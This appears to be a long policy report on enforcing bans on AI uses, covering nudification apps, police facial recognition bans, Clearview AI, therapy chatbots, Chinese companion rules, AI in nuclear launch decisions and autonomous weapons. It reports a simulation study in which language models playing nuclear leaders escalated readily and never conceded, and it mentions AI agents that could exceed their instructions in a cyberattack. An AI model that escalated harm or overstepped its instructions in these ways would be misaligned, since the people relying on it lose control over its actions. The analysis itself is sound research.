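Outsiders can observe advertising more easily because the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to disclose who pays for the adverts they show in the EU. Between February 2026 and its count later that year, Indicator found at least 11,336 adverts for nudification websites on Meta's platforms. Meta eventually removed 85.7 percent of them and took no action on 1,616. The removal rate somewhat overstates Meta's success, since an advert can bring in customers before it is removed. Meta says it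 has acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and 15,000 pages connected with the AI Forensics network alone.

The disclosure rule has not always revealed who was paying. In 2025 the American Sunlight Project's *Meta's Unsuccessful Crackdown* reported that Meta's system accepted text such as "AB" or "111" as an advertiser's business name. For the same nudification apps, Meta displayed accurate business information in Singapore and Taiwan. This suggests Meta could have given European investigators a real company to pursue without any advance in AI detection.

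Payment companies can help identify the people behind a tool and can cut off their income. The apps in the AI Forensics network charged customers through Apple's and Google's payment systems, so both companies should have records of the sellers. In August 2025, American state attorneys general wrote to Apple Pay and Google Pay about payments for such tools, according to International Business Times' *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. But sellers have other ways to get paid. An earlier AI Forensics study of the messaging service Telegram, described by The Decoder, found customers paying with PayPal, cryptocurrencies and Bizum, a Spanish payment service. Some users said they earned a 40 percent commission for bringing in others. Groups that Telegram closed reopened under the same name within hours.

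Websites that host open-weight models could make local use harder by refusing to carry models and add-ons designed for nudification. Hugging Face, one of the largest, prohibits sexual deepfakes made without explicit consent. Some pages that promoted nudification services disappeared from the site after WIRED asked about them, though WIRED could not tell whether its questions were the reason. Hosting sites face the same difficulty as app stores, because most models that could make such images are general tools.

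The European Commission combined several of these approaches on 2 December 2026, the day the AI Act's new bans took effect. It sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking how they kept nudification apps from spreading and whether they had assessed the risks, including gender-based violence. StartupCafe's *Intră în aplicare interzicerea aplicațiilor AI de „nudificare” în Uniunea Europeană* (2026) reports the Commission's explanation that app stores are often the main way people reach these apps and search engines are another. According to The Brussels Times, the Commission also offers a complaint tool for AI systems that the AI Office supervises.

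The requests rest on the Digital Services Act. The AI Act's bans mainly bind those who use an AI system or supply one as their own, whereas an app store carries other companies' apps. Noticias RCN's *Sistemas IA que generan o manipulan imágenes sexuales quedan prohibidos* notes that such a request does not imply that a company has broken the law, though it can lead to an investigation and a fine. The Commission had already asked Apple and Google about nudification apps in October 2025, as part of an inquiry into the protection of minors described in hirado.hu's *Az Európai Bizottság vizsgálja a kiskorúak védelmére vonatkozó szabályok betartását* (2025). The network that AI Forensics uncovered appears to have published its apps during most of the fourteen months between the two requests.

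## How well have bans on AI uses been obeyed?

The EU's authorities have not had their full powers long enough to leave much of a record, but American cities began banning police use of facial recognition in 2019. By May 2024, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted for such bans, according to a Washington Post investigation (MacMillan, 2024). If observation is enough to enforce a ban on a use, these bans should be easy to enforce, because police forces keep records and answer to elected councils.

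### Police facial recognition in three cities

San Francisco was the first US city to ban its departments from using facial recognition. Its Board of Supervisors made it unlawful for any city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology. Some police officers then asked other agencies to run searches for them. The police department told the board about five such requests from 2020 and 2021, which two officers had sent to a regional intelligence centre and to the police in neighbouring Daly City. None produced a match. A police spokesman acknowledged to MacMillan that the requests broke the ordinance, but the city did not penalise the department.

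Two months later, the San Francisco Standard's *SFPD skirted facial-recognition ban, lawsuit says* (2024) reported a higher count. The police had admitted six breaches, and Secure Justice, a non-profit whose director helped to draft the ordinance, was suing the city. Without having to test any software, the group had found records of at least seven more requests, by at least six other officers. The department had left these out of its 2023 annual report, although the ordinance requires it to report such violations. These are claims in a lawsuit, but the complaint includes screenshots, and some of the officers had titled their emails "Facial Recognition".

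Other breaches might leave no such email. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, told MacMillan that the police often sent a suspect's picture to nearby forces, which might then search for the face without being asked and send back a name. The department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". But the head of the intelligence centre said his analysts always pass on a lead when they get a match.

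Austin's city council had tried to close that gap. Its 2020 resolution forbids city employees to use facial recognition or information obtained from it, except in imminent danger and with the city manager's approval. But between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers emailed the police in Leander, a suburb, at least six times to ask for face searches. In at least seven other cases, Leander sent results without a clear request. Some of the 13 searches appear to have found the suspect. Austin's police department said that nobody had authorised the searches and promised a review. MacMillan learned of them through public records requests and confidential sources.

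The loophole was already known three years earlier, when The Markup (2021) examined 17 bans and some police forces said they could still use results from other agencies. Before Pittsburgh passed its ban, councillor Ricky Burgess warned that it would be "window dressing" because the city's police had access to facial recognition through the state.

New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020, then relaxed the ban in 2022 to allow searches in specific cases of violent crime. Meanwhile, Project NOLA, a non-profit run by a former police officer, had installed more than 200 facial recognition cameras at businesses and homes (Agaro, 2025). The cameras compared passing faces with a list of wanted people and sent possible matches to officers' phones. The police used these alerts for at least two years, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025), and paused them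 in April 2025 while The Washington Post was asking about them.

The police superintendent said the alerts might not comply with the ordinance, and eWeek reports that the department began investigating how many officers had used them and how often the matches were wrong. Project NOLA claimed to have helped with 34 arrests. The Tulane Hullabaloo, a student newspaper citing the Post's findings, reports that four of the people arrested faced charges for nonviolent crimes, which the 2022 exception did not cover. The head of Project NOLA says in WBHM's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* that he had been open about the technology from the start, which, if true, gave the city two years to notice it.

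None of this led to stricter laws. In 2025 the New Orleans council considered an ordinance to authorise the live system. Vogel's *Battle Over Facial Recognition in New Orleans Will Shape Future of Surveillance* says it would have been the first such ordinance in the United States. In September 2026 an advocate for former prisoners complained in The Lens' *It is time for New Orleans to pause on surveillance technology* that nobody had been held accountable for the breach.

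In March 2024, San Francisco's voters passed Proposition E, which lets the police acquire a new surveillance tool and wait up to a year to ask for approval, but leaves the ban on facial recognition in place. According to Cybernews' *San Francisco wants to police its people with Israeli-made tech*, the police began using BriefCam, a video search program, in August 2026 without its facial recognition feature. This complies with the ban in a sense, but the program can still track people across many cameras, and critics say it can pick them out by traits such as height, gender and race.

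Secure Justice could sue San Francisco because the ordinance lets private parties go to court if the city fails to correct a breach within 30 days of notice. The EFF, a digital rights group, calls this right essential because officials rarely have the resources to police other officials. 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025) reports that in October 2025 a city supervisor, Matt Dorsey, proposed leaving enforcement to the district attorney and the city attorney, arguing that the law encourages baseless and costly lawsuits. But the district attorney works with the police, and the city attorney represents them. Secure Justice was still in litigation in the summer of 2026.

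### Clearview AI and the fines it hasn't paid

Leander's police had a contract with Clearview AI, the company that the Italian, French and Dutch data protection authorities fined. Greece also fined it €20 million, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*, and France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not obeyed an order to stop and delete its data. The fines total more than €95 million.

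The authorities have had much more trouble collecting fines than proving breaches. By April 2025, Italy had received nothing from Clearview, and its residents' faces were still on the company's servers, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. Three years after the decision, an Italian commissioner was asking the US Federal Trade Commission to help notify the company officially. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025) described similar frustration in Greece and elsewhere that same month.

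Clearview says it has no office or customers in the EU. heise online's *Clearview* explains that because the company has no branch there, no single authority can act for the whole Union, and each may fine it only on behalf of people in its own country. JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024) reports that Clearview can no longer appeal the Dutch fine because it never formally objected. Its chief legal officer called the decision unlawful and unenforceable. Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* reports that the Dutch regulator has since looked into holding the company's directors personally liable. That might work better, since a director may want to visit Europe even if the company has no assets there to seize.

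Clearview appealed its £7.5 million fine in Britain. Carter's *Dutch Regulator Fines Clearview AI £25.6M* notes that it won its first appeal in 2023, on the ground that British data protection law did not cover a service for foreign law enforcement. In October 2025, more than three years after the fine, a higher tribunal rejected that reading of the law and sent the case back.

American courts can reach the company more easily. In June 2024 it agreed to a preliminary settlement of a class action under Illinois's biometric privacy law, though Compliance Week reports that the settlement would compensate people by giving them a stake in the company.

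The AI Act's scraping ban would not necessarily help the Europeans in the database. The Act covers a foreign company if it supplies a system in the EU or if somebody uses the system's output there. A company operating in America that scrapes images of Europeans' faces for American police may therefore not break the ban.

### Therapy chatbots in Illinois

In August 2025, the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* limited the use of AI in psychotherapy, aiming to ensure that qualified people provide therapy. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work and, with the patient's written consent, for some other support. They may not let it treat patients by itself, converse with them therapeutically, detect their emotions or write treatment plans that no therapist reviews. IDFPR, the state's professional regulator, announced the law in *Gov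 Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) and can investigate suspected breaches and impose fines of up to $10,000.

The makers of Ash, a therapy chatbot, quickly blocked users in Illinois until the requirements became clearer, according to Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*. That page is a machine-written news summary, so it is weak evidence. But the response makes sense, because a company that advertises therapy can hardly deny offering it, and blocking one state costs it little.

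The law is much less likely to change what people do with general chatbots. Data Privacy + Security Insider (2025) reports that it exempts self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy", and a company might try to claim that exemption by calling its product a wellness companion. Someone who talks to a general chatbot about her depression every night may get much the same conversation as before. Enforcement also depends on complaints, according to Particle.news, and a user who likes the chatbot has no reason to make one. A therapist who pastes session notes into a chatbot and copies out a treatment plan would be even harder to catch, because the patient would not see it.

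### Human-like chatbots in China

In April 2026 China's internet regulator and four other departments issued rules on AI services that imitate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. The rules apply from 15 July (Jiang 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). They forbid companies to offer virtual companions or romantic partners to minors, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The services remain lawful for adults, but providers must warn against excessive use, intervene when a user seems addicted and avoid content that fosters dependence at the expense of real relationships. The rules also require safety assessments (Latham & Watkins 2026, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*).

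The largest platforms acted before the rules took effect. Tencent withdrew a feature for custom AI characters from its Yuanbao chatbot in June. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba announced in early July that they would do the same. The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* says Alibaba's Qwen planned to remove its human-like agents on 10 July and some further features on 15 July, and ByteDance's Doubao planned to close its own feature on 15 July too. Doubao had more than 300 million monthly users, though only some would have used the feature. Users protested at losing their chat histories, and one woman told Fortune (2026) that it was as if her parents had forced her and her AI boyfriend apart.

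This is the most visible compliance in any of these cases, and the companies went further than the rules required by also closing a service that adults could lawfully use. Yicai Global's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* reports that they cited uncertainty about the new rules. Checking whether someone is under 18 is fairly easy, at least with proof of age, but it is much harder to tell when an adult's attachment to a chatbot has begun to crowd out real relationships. A company that is unsure what the rules prohibit may prefer to restrict more than they require.

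Some of the activity probably moved elsewhere. ByteDance's notice directed users to a separate companion app, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*. Anyone can see that a feature has disappeared from Doubao, but an inspector would need the companion app's records, and perhaps some tests with dummy accounts, to learn whether it keeps children out and detects addicted adults.

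### Records, reach and knowledge

| Case | Was the user a public body with records? | Was the supplier within the enforcer's reach? | Did the people affected know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and Austin | Yes | No, other agencies ran the searches | Seldom |
| New Orleans | Yes | Yes, the cameras were local | Seldom |
| Clearview AI in Europe | No | No | Seldom |
| Illinois therapy law | Mostly not | Yes, if the company does business in the state | Usually, for a chatbot; not always, for a therapist's private use |
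| China's rules | No | Yes | Yes |

Records helped outsiders to prove breaches but did little to prevent them. Officers in San Francisco wrote openly about forbidden searches in emails that the public could later request. They may have thought that nobody would read the emails, or that nothing would happen if somebody did, and for several years they faced no consequences. Private companies don't have to give the public such access, so a journalist could not use a records request to uncover a bank's forbidden face searches. An employee could still reveal them, as could a regulator with a legal demand.

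Whether the government has power over the supplier seems to matter more. ByteDance and Alibaba depend on their government's goodwill for their whole business, so keeping one feature was not worth a dispute. Clearview could ignore a French order because France controlled nothing the company needed. San Francisco and Austin could discipline their own officers but had no authority over the agencies that ran the searches. Authority also has no effect if nobody uses it. In New Orleans, the cameras hung in the city's own streets, but the alerts continued until reporters asked about them.

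People who know what has happened to them can complain or sue, but suspects rarely learn that software picked them out. MacMillan explains that police reports seldom mention a face search and that prosecutors in most places need not disclose one, because the authorities treat the result as a lead, not proof. Even people who find out may get little response. In 2026 a man who had worked with a youth charity in New Orleans was wrongly linked to a crime after a casino gave the police facial recognition information. In The Lens' *Recognition is powerful. Accountability is even more powerful* (2026), he describes writing letters, hiring a lawyer and asking for an apology, mostly without an answer. Bans on police use also may not bind the business that does the scanning. San Francisco's ordinance, for example, doesn't cover private companies.

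These few cases are enough to refute the idea that a ban will hold merely because breaches are easy to prove. They don't show which of the three conditions makes a ban hold, because they differ in too many other ways. The Chinese rules were also new, came from an authoritarian state and applied to a feature that the companies could easily give up, whereas detectives had a strong reason to want face searches. The cases also don't show how often bans are obeyed, because journalists and campaigners went looking for violations and don't publish stories about police forces that ran no searches. Brian Hofer, the director of Secure Justice, told The San Francisco Standard that six of the eight Californian jurisdictions with surveillance ordinances were complying with them, and that San Francisco was "by far the worst".

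The number of known breaches also depends on record-keeping. San Francisco's licence plate readers keep a log of searches, and a routine police audit in May 2026 found nearly 300 improper ones in a year, according to 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?*. The 13 face searches that San Francisco's police admitted or Secure Justice alleged came from emails and reports over several years. The difference may be due more to the log than to how often officers broke each rule.

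## What would a ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions forbid, and could anyone check it?

A ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions could in principle be enforced without evaluating a model, since it depends on whether a person or a machine made the decision. But a rival government has almost no way to find that out, because the ban would apply to some of the most secret systems any government owns. By contrast, journalists and campaigners were able to prove that American police forces had broken their bans on facial recognition because they could obtain the officers' emails.

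### What governments have promised

In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former senior arms control official at the US National Security Council, says the first official commitment came in the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review. In it, the government promised to keep "a human in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted versions of the promise later that year. Chris McGuire, another former official in the discussion, recalls that when he suggested a similar statement at the White House in 2021, Defense Department officials found the idea weird.

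On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Vaddi would not call this an agreement, but he counts it as a win that both governments included the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting. The US Congress included a similar statement of policy in its defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year, which guides officials but carries no penalty. Under that statement, AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

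The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demands human control and oversight over all of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves. It invites those states to tell other governments how they put the policies into practice, but only voluntarily and without prejudice to national security.

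The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution does not bind states. Every nuclear-weapon state abstained or voted against it (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*). Neither China nor the United States therefore supported it, although it cites their 2024 statement with approval.

The United States voted against resolution 80/23. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects this vote with an American objection to a companion resolution on military AI in general. The delegation said the companion risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. The companion won much more support, with 167 votes in favour and 5 against, and Russia and the United States were among the five. The difference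 may be partly because resolution 80/23 asks nuclear states for more than most of them had promised. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) attributes resolution 80/23's limited effect to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session. During that session, in October 2026, India told the disarmament committee it supported the principle that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

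Other nuclear diplomacy in 2026 achieved little. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February. According to Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the five-yearly review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed document, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles.

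Donald Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. This is broader than the 2024 sentence because it also covers conventional operations, but weaker because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

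The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Trump promised "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

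On 19 November Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin, and the three issued a joint declaration. The text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), commits them to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI. It sets no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

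### From sensor to launch

A nuclear launch in response to an attack follows a chain of steps. Satellites and radars record heat and movement. A warning centre judges whether the signals are missiles, and officers then assess who fired them, how many there are and where they will land. Planners present possible responses. A leader chooses one, and crews check that the order is genuine and carry it out.

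The table compares three of the texts. The entries on coverage are readings of the wording, since no government has published a step-by-step interpretation.

| Step | Possible work for AI | Biden–Xi sentence, 2024 | US policy, 2022 | UN resolution, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Separating real signals from noise | Not covered | Covered if critical to informing the president | Covered |
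| Warning | Recognising a missile launch | Not covered | Human must take part | Covered |
| Assessment | Estimating the attack's size, origin and targets | Not covered | Human must take part | Covered |
| Options | Drafting or ranking responses | Not covered | Human must take part | Covered |
| Decision | Choosing whether and how to respond | Human must control it | Human must take part | Covered |
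| Launch | Relaying or carrying out the order | Unclear | Human must take part | Covered |

None of the three texts forbids AI at the earlier steps. McGuire says people often misstate the principle as "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications), which he considers profoundly wrong. He expects AI to help enormously with early warning and detection, and wants to reserve for the president only the decision to use the weapons.

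Armed forces already use AI for some of this work, although public evidence rarely shows exactly where. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director Daryl Kimball, quotes two commanders of American nuclear forces. In October 2024 one said that advanced AI provided "decision advantage" and might help integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively. In March 2026 his successor said that AI had become integral to the command's mission because it helped analyse and interpret vast streams of data. This suggests that AI is used in warning, assessment or planning, though the work could also include routine tasks such as maintenance. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute sees signs that the United States and China are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and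 related systems.

A ban that names AI might also fail to cover older automation. Vaddi mentions Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a Soviet system designed to make retaliation possible even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Such a system could run on fixed rules, without machine learning. The Biden–Xi sentence avoids this gap because it calls for human control over the decision, whatever kind of machine is involved.

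### Relying on a machine's assessment

A president can formally make the launch decision and still have very little control over it. Suppose a screen shows, with 97 percent confidence, that forty missiles will arrive in twelve minutes, and lists three possible responses. She has perhaps five minutes to choose. If a model misclassified the sensor data, her choice will be based on that error. If it generated the list of responses, she may never learn about a fourth option. She still gives the order herself, so this does not violate the 2024 commitment.

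People under pressure tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment, which is known as *automation bias*. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball warns that this is especially dangerous with AI systems, which often present wrong answers confidently. He also worries that commanders will receive machine-generated lists of options that leave out more creative responses. He considers the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient, partly because governments have not agreed on definitions or on a way to hold anyone accountable.

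Human checks can also be less independent than they look. Suppose a country relies on infrared satellites and radar, and each gives a false alarm on one night in a thousand, for unrelated reasons. Both will give false alarms on the same night about once in a million nights. But if a single AI model interprets the data from both, and a flaw in that model causes the false alarms, both may give false alarms together once in a thousand nights, or roughly every three years, and the officers would see what looked like two separate confirmations.

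Records of past behaviour would not show whether an officer carefully checks the model's verdicts or just presses the button. If she has accepted the verdict in 500 drills, the log looks the same either way. The drills would have to include wrong verdicts to show whether she can catch them.

A defender of AI in warning systems can reply that people make mistakes too, and that a model would give the president better information if it could tell rocket launches from sunlight on clouds better than a tired officer. That may well be true, but somebody would have to test the model to find out. Trusting the information behind a launch decision therefore requires model evaluation, even if a rule about who makes the decision does not.

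### Models in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study, provides some evidence on how language models behave in nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 described options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and the opponent could not tell.

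| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are based on only 14 appearances per model, counting both sides of each model's game against itself, so Gemini's 7 percent is a single case. That was the only time a model deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but both times the accident rule had escalated a less extreme choice.

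Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario. Eight of the options were concessions of various sizes, but no model chose one, even when it was losing.

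The study does not show how often a real system would recommend a nuclear strike. The models played characters in a game that one side could win, and one of the two characters was a risk-tolerant leader. No human players took part for comparison. Payne says that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), whom he cites, did compare language models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive.

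These results support keeping models away from the final decision, which governments say they intend to do anyway. The results matter more for the earlier steps. A model that never concedes when it plays a leader might also omit concessions when it drafts options for one, and the Biden–Xi sentence would not prevent this. Payne did not, however, test models as advisers.

### What a rival could check

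Past arms control treaties relied partly on counting missile silos, submarine bases and bombers, which satellites can photograph. An AI model is software, so a government could connect one to its command network overnight without changing anything visible from above.

Inspectors inside a command centre would do only slightly better. They could compare a digital fingerprint of the installed software with that of a version the host had declared earlier. A match would show that the computer held the declared program at that moment, but the host could replace the program after the inspectors left or keep another computer elsewhere. Inspectors who read the code might also find ways to attack it, so the host would have good reason to refuse to show it to them.

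Finding AI would not prove a breach either, because the 2024 sentence permits AI in every step before the decision. To confirm compliance, the inspectors would have to show that no model could give or carry out the order, which means checking every connection between the computers and the weapons.

Several measures could make a commitment more credible. They differ in how much a rival could learn from them.

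| Measure | How it would work | What it would show a rival | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical separation | No cable or radio link joins AI systems to launch equipment | The inspected equipment had no such link that day | Links at other sites, and advice that people carry across |
| One-way data link | Hardware lets data flow to an AI system but lets nothing return | The inspected link could not carry a command back | Other links, and how far officers trust what the AI reports |
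| Two-person procedure | Two people must each act before a launch can proceed | In a demonstration, that the procedure exists | Whether both rely on the same machine's assessment |
| Declaration | A government states where it does and does not use AI | What it is prepared to say, for comparison with intelligence | Whether the statement is true |
| Exercise | Crews work with the AI switched off or reject a planted false alarm | Crews can work without the AI | What they would do in a war |

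Requirements for physical separation or one-way links are easier to verify than rules about software, because an engineer can inspect cables and circuits instead of a trained model. A rival would still need access to the building to inspect them. Kimball's proposed automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation, would be harder to verify if they were software.

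Exercises are the only measure in the table that addresses automation bias. A country could invite observers to watch a crew receive a convincing false alarm and reject it. The host might stage the exercise with its best crew, but it would still have to write a procedure for questioning the system's warnings.

### The proposals by Sisson and Jiang

The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals that cover more than the launch decision, published in September 2026 by two members of a long-running American–Chinese dialogue on AI and national security. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued that only humans should have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed red lines against AI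 that, on its own, decides to use nuclear weapons or attacks nuclear command systems, and also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare.

A ban on AI in launch decisions would not cover some dangerous cyberattacks. An AI agent that broke into a warning network could lead its victim to expect a nuclear strike, even if no AI had been involved in a launch decision. The intrusion would leave evidence in the victim's own networks, but that evidence might not show whether a person had ordered the attack, or whether the agent had malfunctioned or exceeded its instructions.

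Jiang therefore proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, through which one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Automated cyber exchanges could escalate within minutes, and the existing crisis line gives little reason for confidence that Chinese officials would answer in time. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that they refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the United States until the leadership has settled on a response, which may take days.

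Jiang also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different degrees of automation. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

### Is an uncheckable promise worth making?

Leaders have their own strong reason to keep AI out of launch decisions. A mistaken launch would probably bring retaliation on their country, and few leaders would willingly give a machine the power to start a war. By contrast, a government that secretly keeps extra missiles may gain an advantage over its rival. A ban on AI in launch decisions therefore needs less verification than a limit on missiles, because each side benefits from complying even if the other cheats.

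A public commitment can also affect a government's own staff. An officer who objects to a proposed system can cite it, and legislators can ask how the armed forces are carrying it out. McGuire's account of the puzzled reaction in 2021 suggests that some officials had barely thought about the subject before somebody proposed a sentence about it. Diplomats can also build on the commitment. Vaddi says that much of the discussion outside government has moved on to how to put the shared statements into practice.

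Perry World House is fairly optimistic about further agreements. It argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement would not go out of date as quickly as the pace of AI research suggests. Commercial testing standards are also partly public, and governments could refer to them without revealing secret programmes.

The first argument against relying on such a promise is that a government that expects a first strike to kill its leaders may want a system that can retaliate without them. The promise will be least reliable in that situation. Payne also cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automation may be more credible because they leave less room for human restraint. A government would have to advertise its automation to gain that credibility, so this gives it more reason to abandon the promise openly than to cheat.

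Critics can also object that governments have given up something they hardly wanted. Perry World House says governments have found it relatively easy to disavow a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, and that AI's greater military effects come from how organisations use it. If leaders act as if the 2024 sentence solved the problem, they may put less effort into testing warning systems or giving themselves more time to decide.

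This is a better reason to add to the promise than to withdraw it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards. Governments can adopt some of these safeguards without waiting for an agreement. Separate networks, crews trained to question the machine's output and independent checks on warnings would protect a country from its own mistakes, whether or not its rivals could verify that these measures were in place.

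## Can human control over an autonomous weapon be checked without inspecting the weapon?

Armies use autonomous weapons in the open, so outsiders have more evidence about them than about plans for a nuclear launch. Soldiers film strikes, survivors describe them and investigators examine the wreckage. But a rule on human control concerns who or what chose the target, and footage of an explosion rarely shows that. The EU's AI Act exempts purely military systems, so limits on these weapons have to come from an army's own rules, a treaty or the companies that supply the software.

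### What counts as human control

An autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks it without anyone approving the strike. As News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Such a weapon need not use AI. A drone is not autonomous if a remote pilot makes all the decisions about targets.

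Many campaigners want the law to require *meaningful human control*, a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Governments have never agreed on a definition. On a strict reading, a person must make an informed and effective decision over each use of force, which means knowing what she is attacking and having time to refuse. On a looser reading, a commander has enough control if he restricts the weapon to a small area, a few hours and one kind of target. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons listed limits like these in its 2023 report. An inspector would enforce the strict version by looking for a decision before every strike, and the looser one by comparing the commander's limits with a map of where and when the strikes fell. That comparison is easier if the army discloses the limits.

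The American standard is vaguer. The Pentagon says Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to build each weapon so that the people in charge of it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The directive doesn't explicitly require a person to approve each target, and what is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

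The latest public version of the directive is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 text. On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump ordered an update within 90 days, partly to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", a phrase Senator Gallego's office quoted when the senator objected. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the order also requires a yearly review. The deadline passed in early September, and the department does not appear to have published a new text by early December. Congress may write the standard into law in the meantime. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a draft defence bill would require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment".

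The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) favours a *two-tier* approach, in which states would ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and restrict the development and use of all others. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would ban weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control. These proposals combine rules that require testing the weapon, such as a ban on unpredictable ones, with rules about conduct, such as a limit on where an army may use it.

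### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2026 the convention's expert group reached consensus on the elements of a possible set of rules, but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding.

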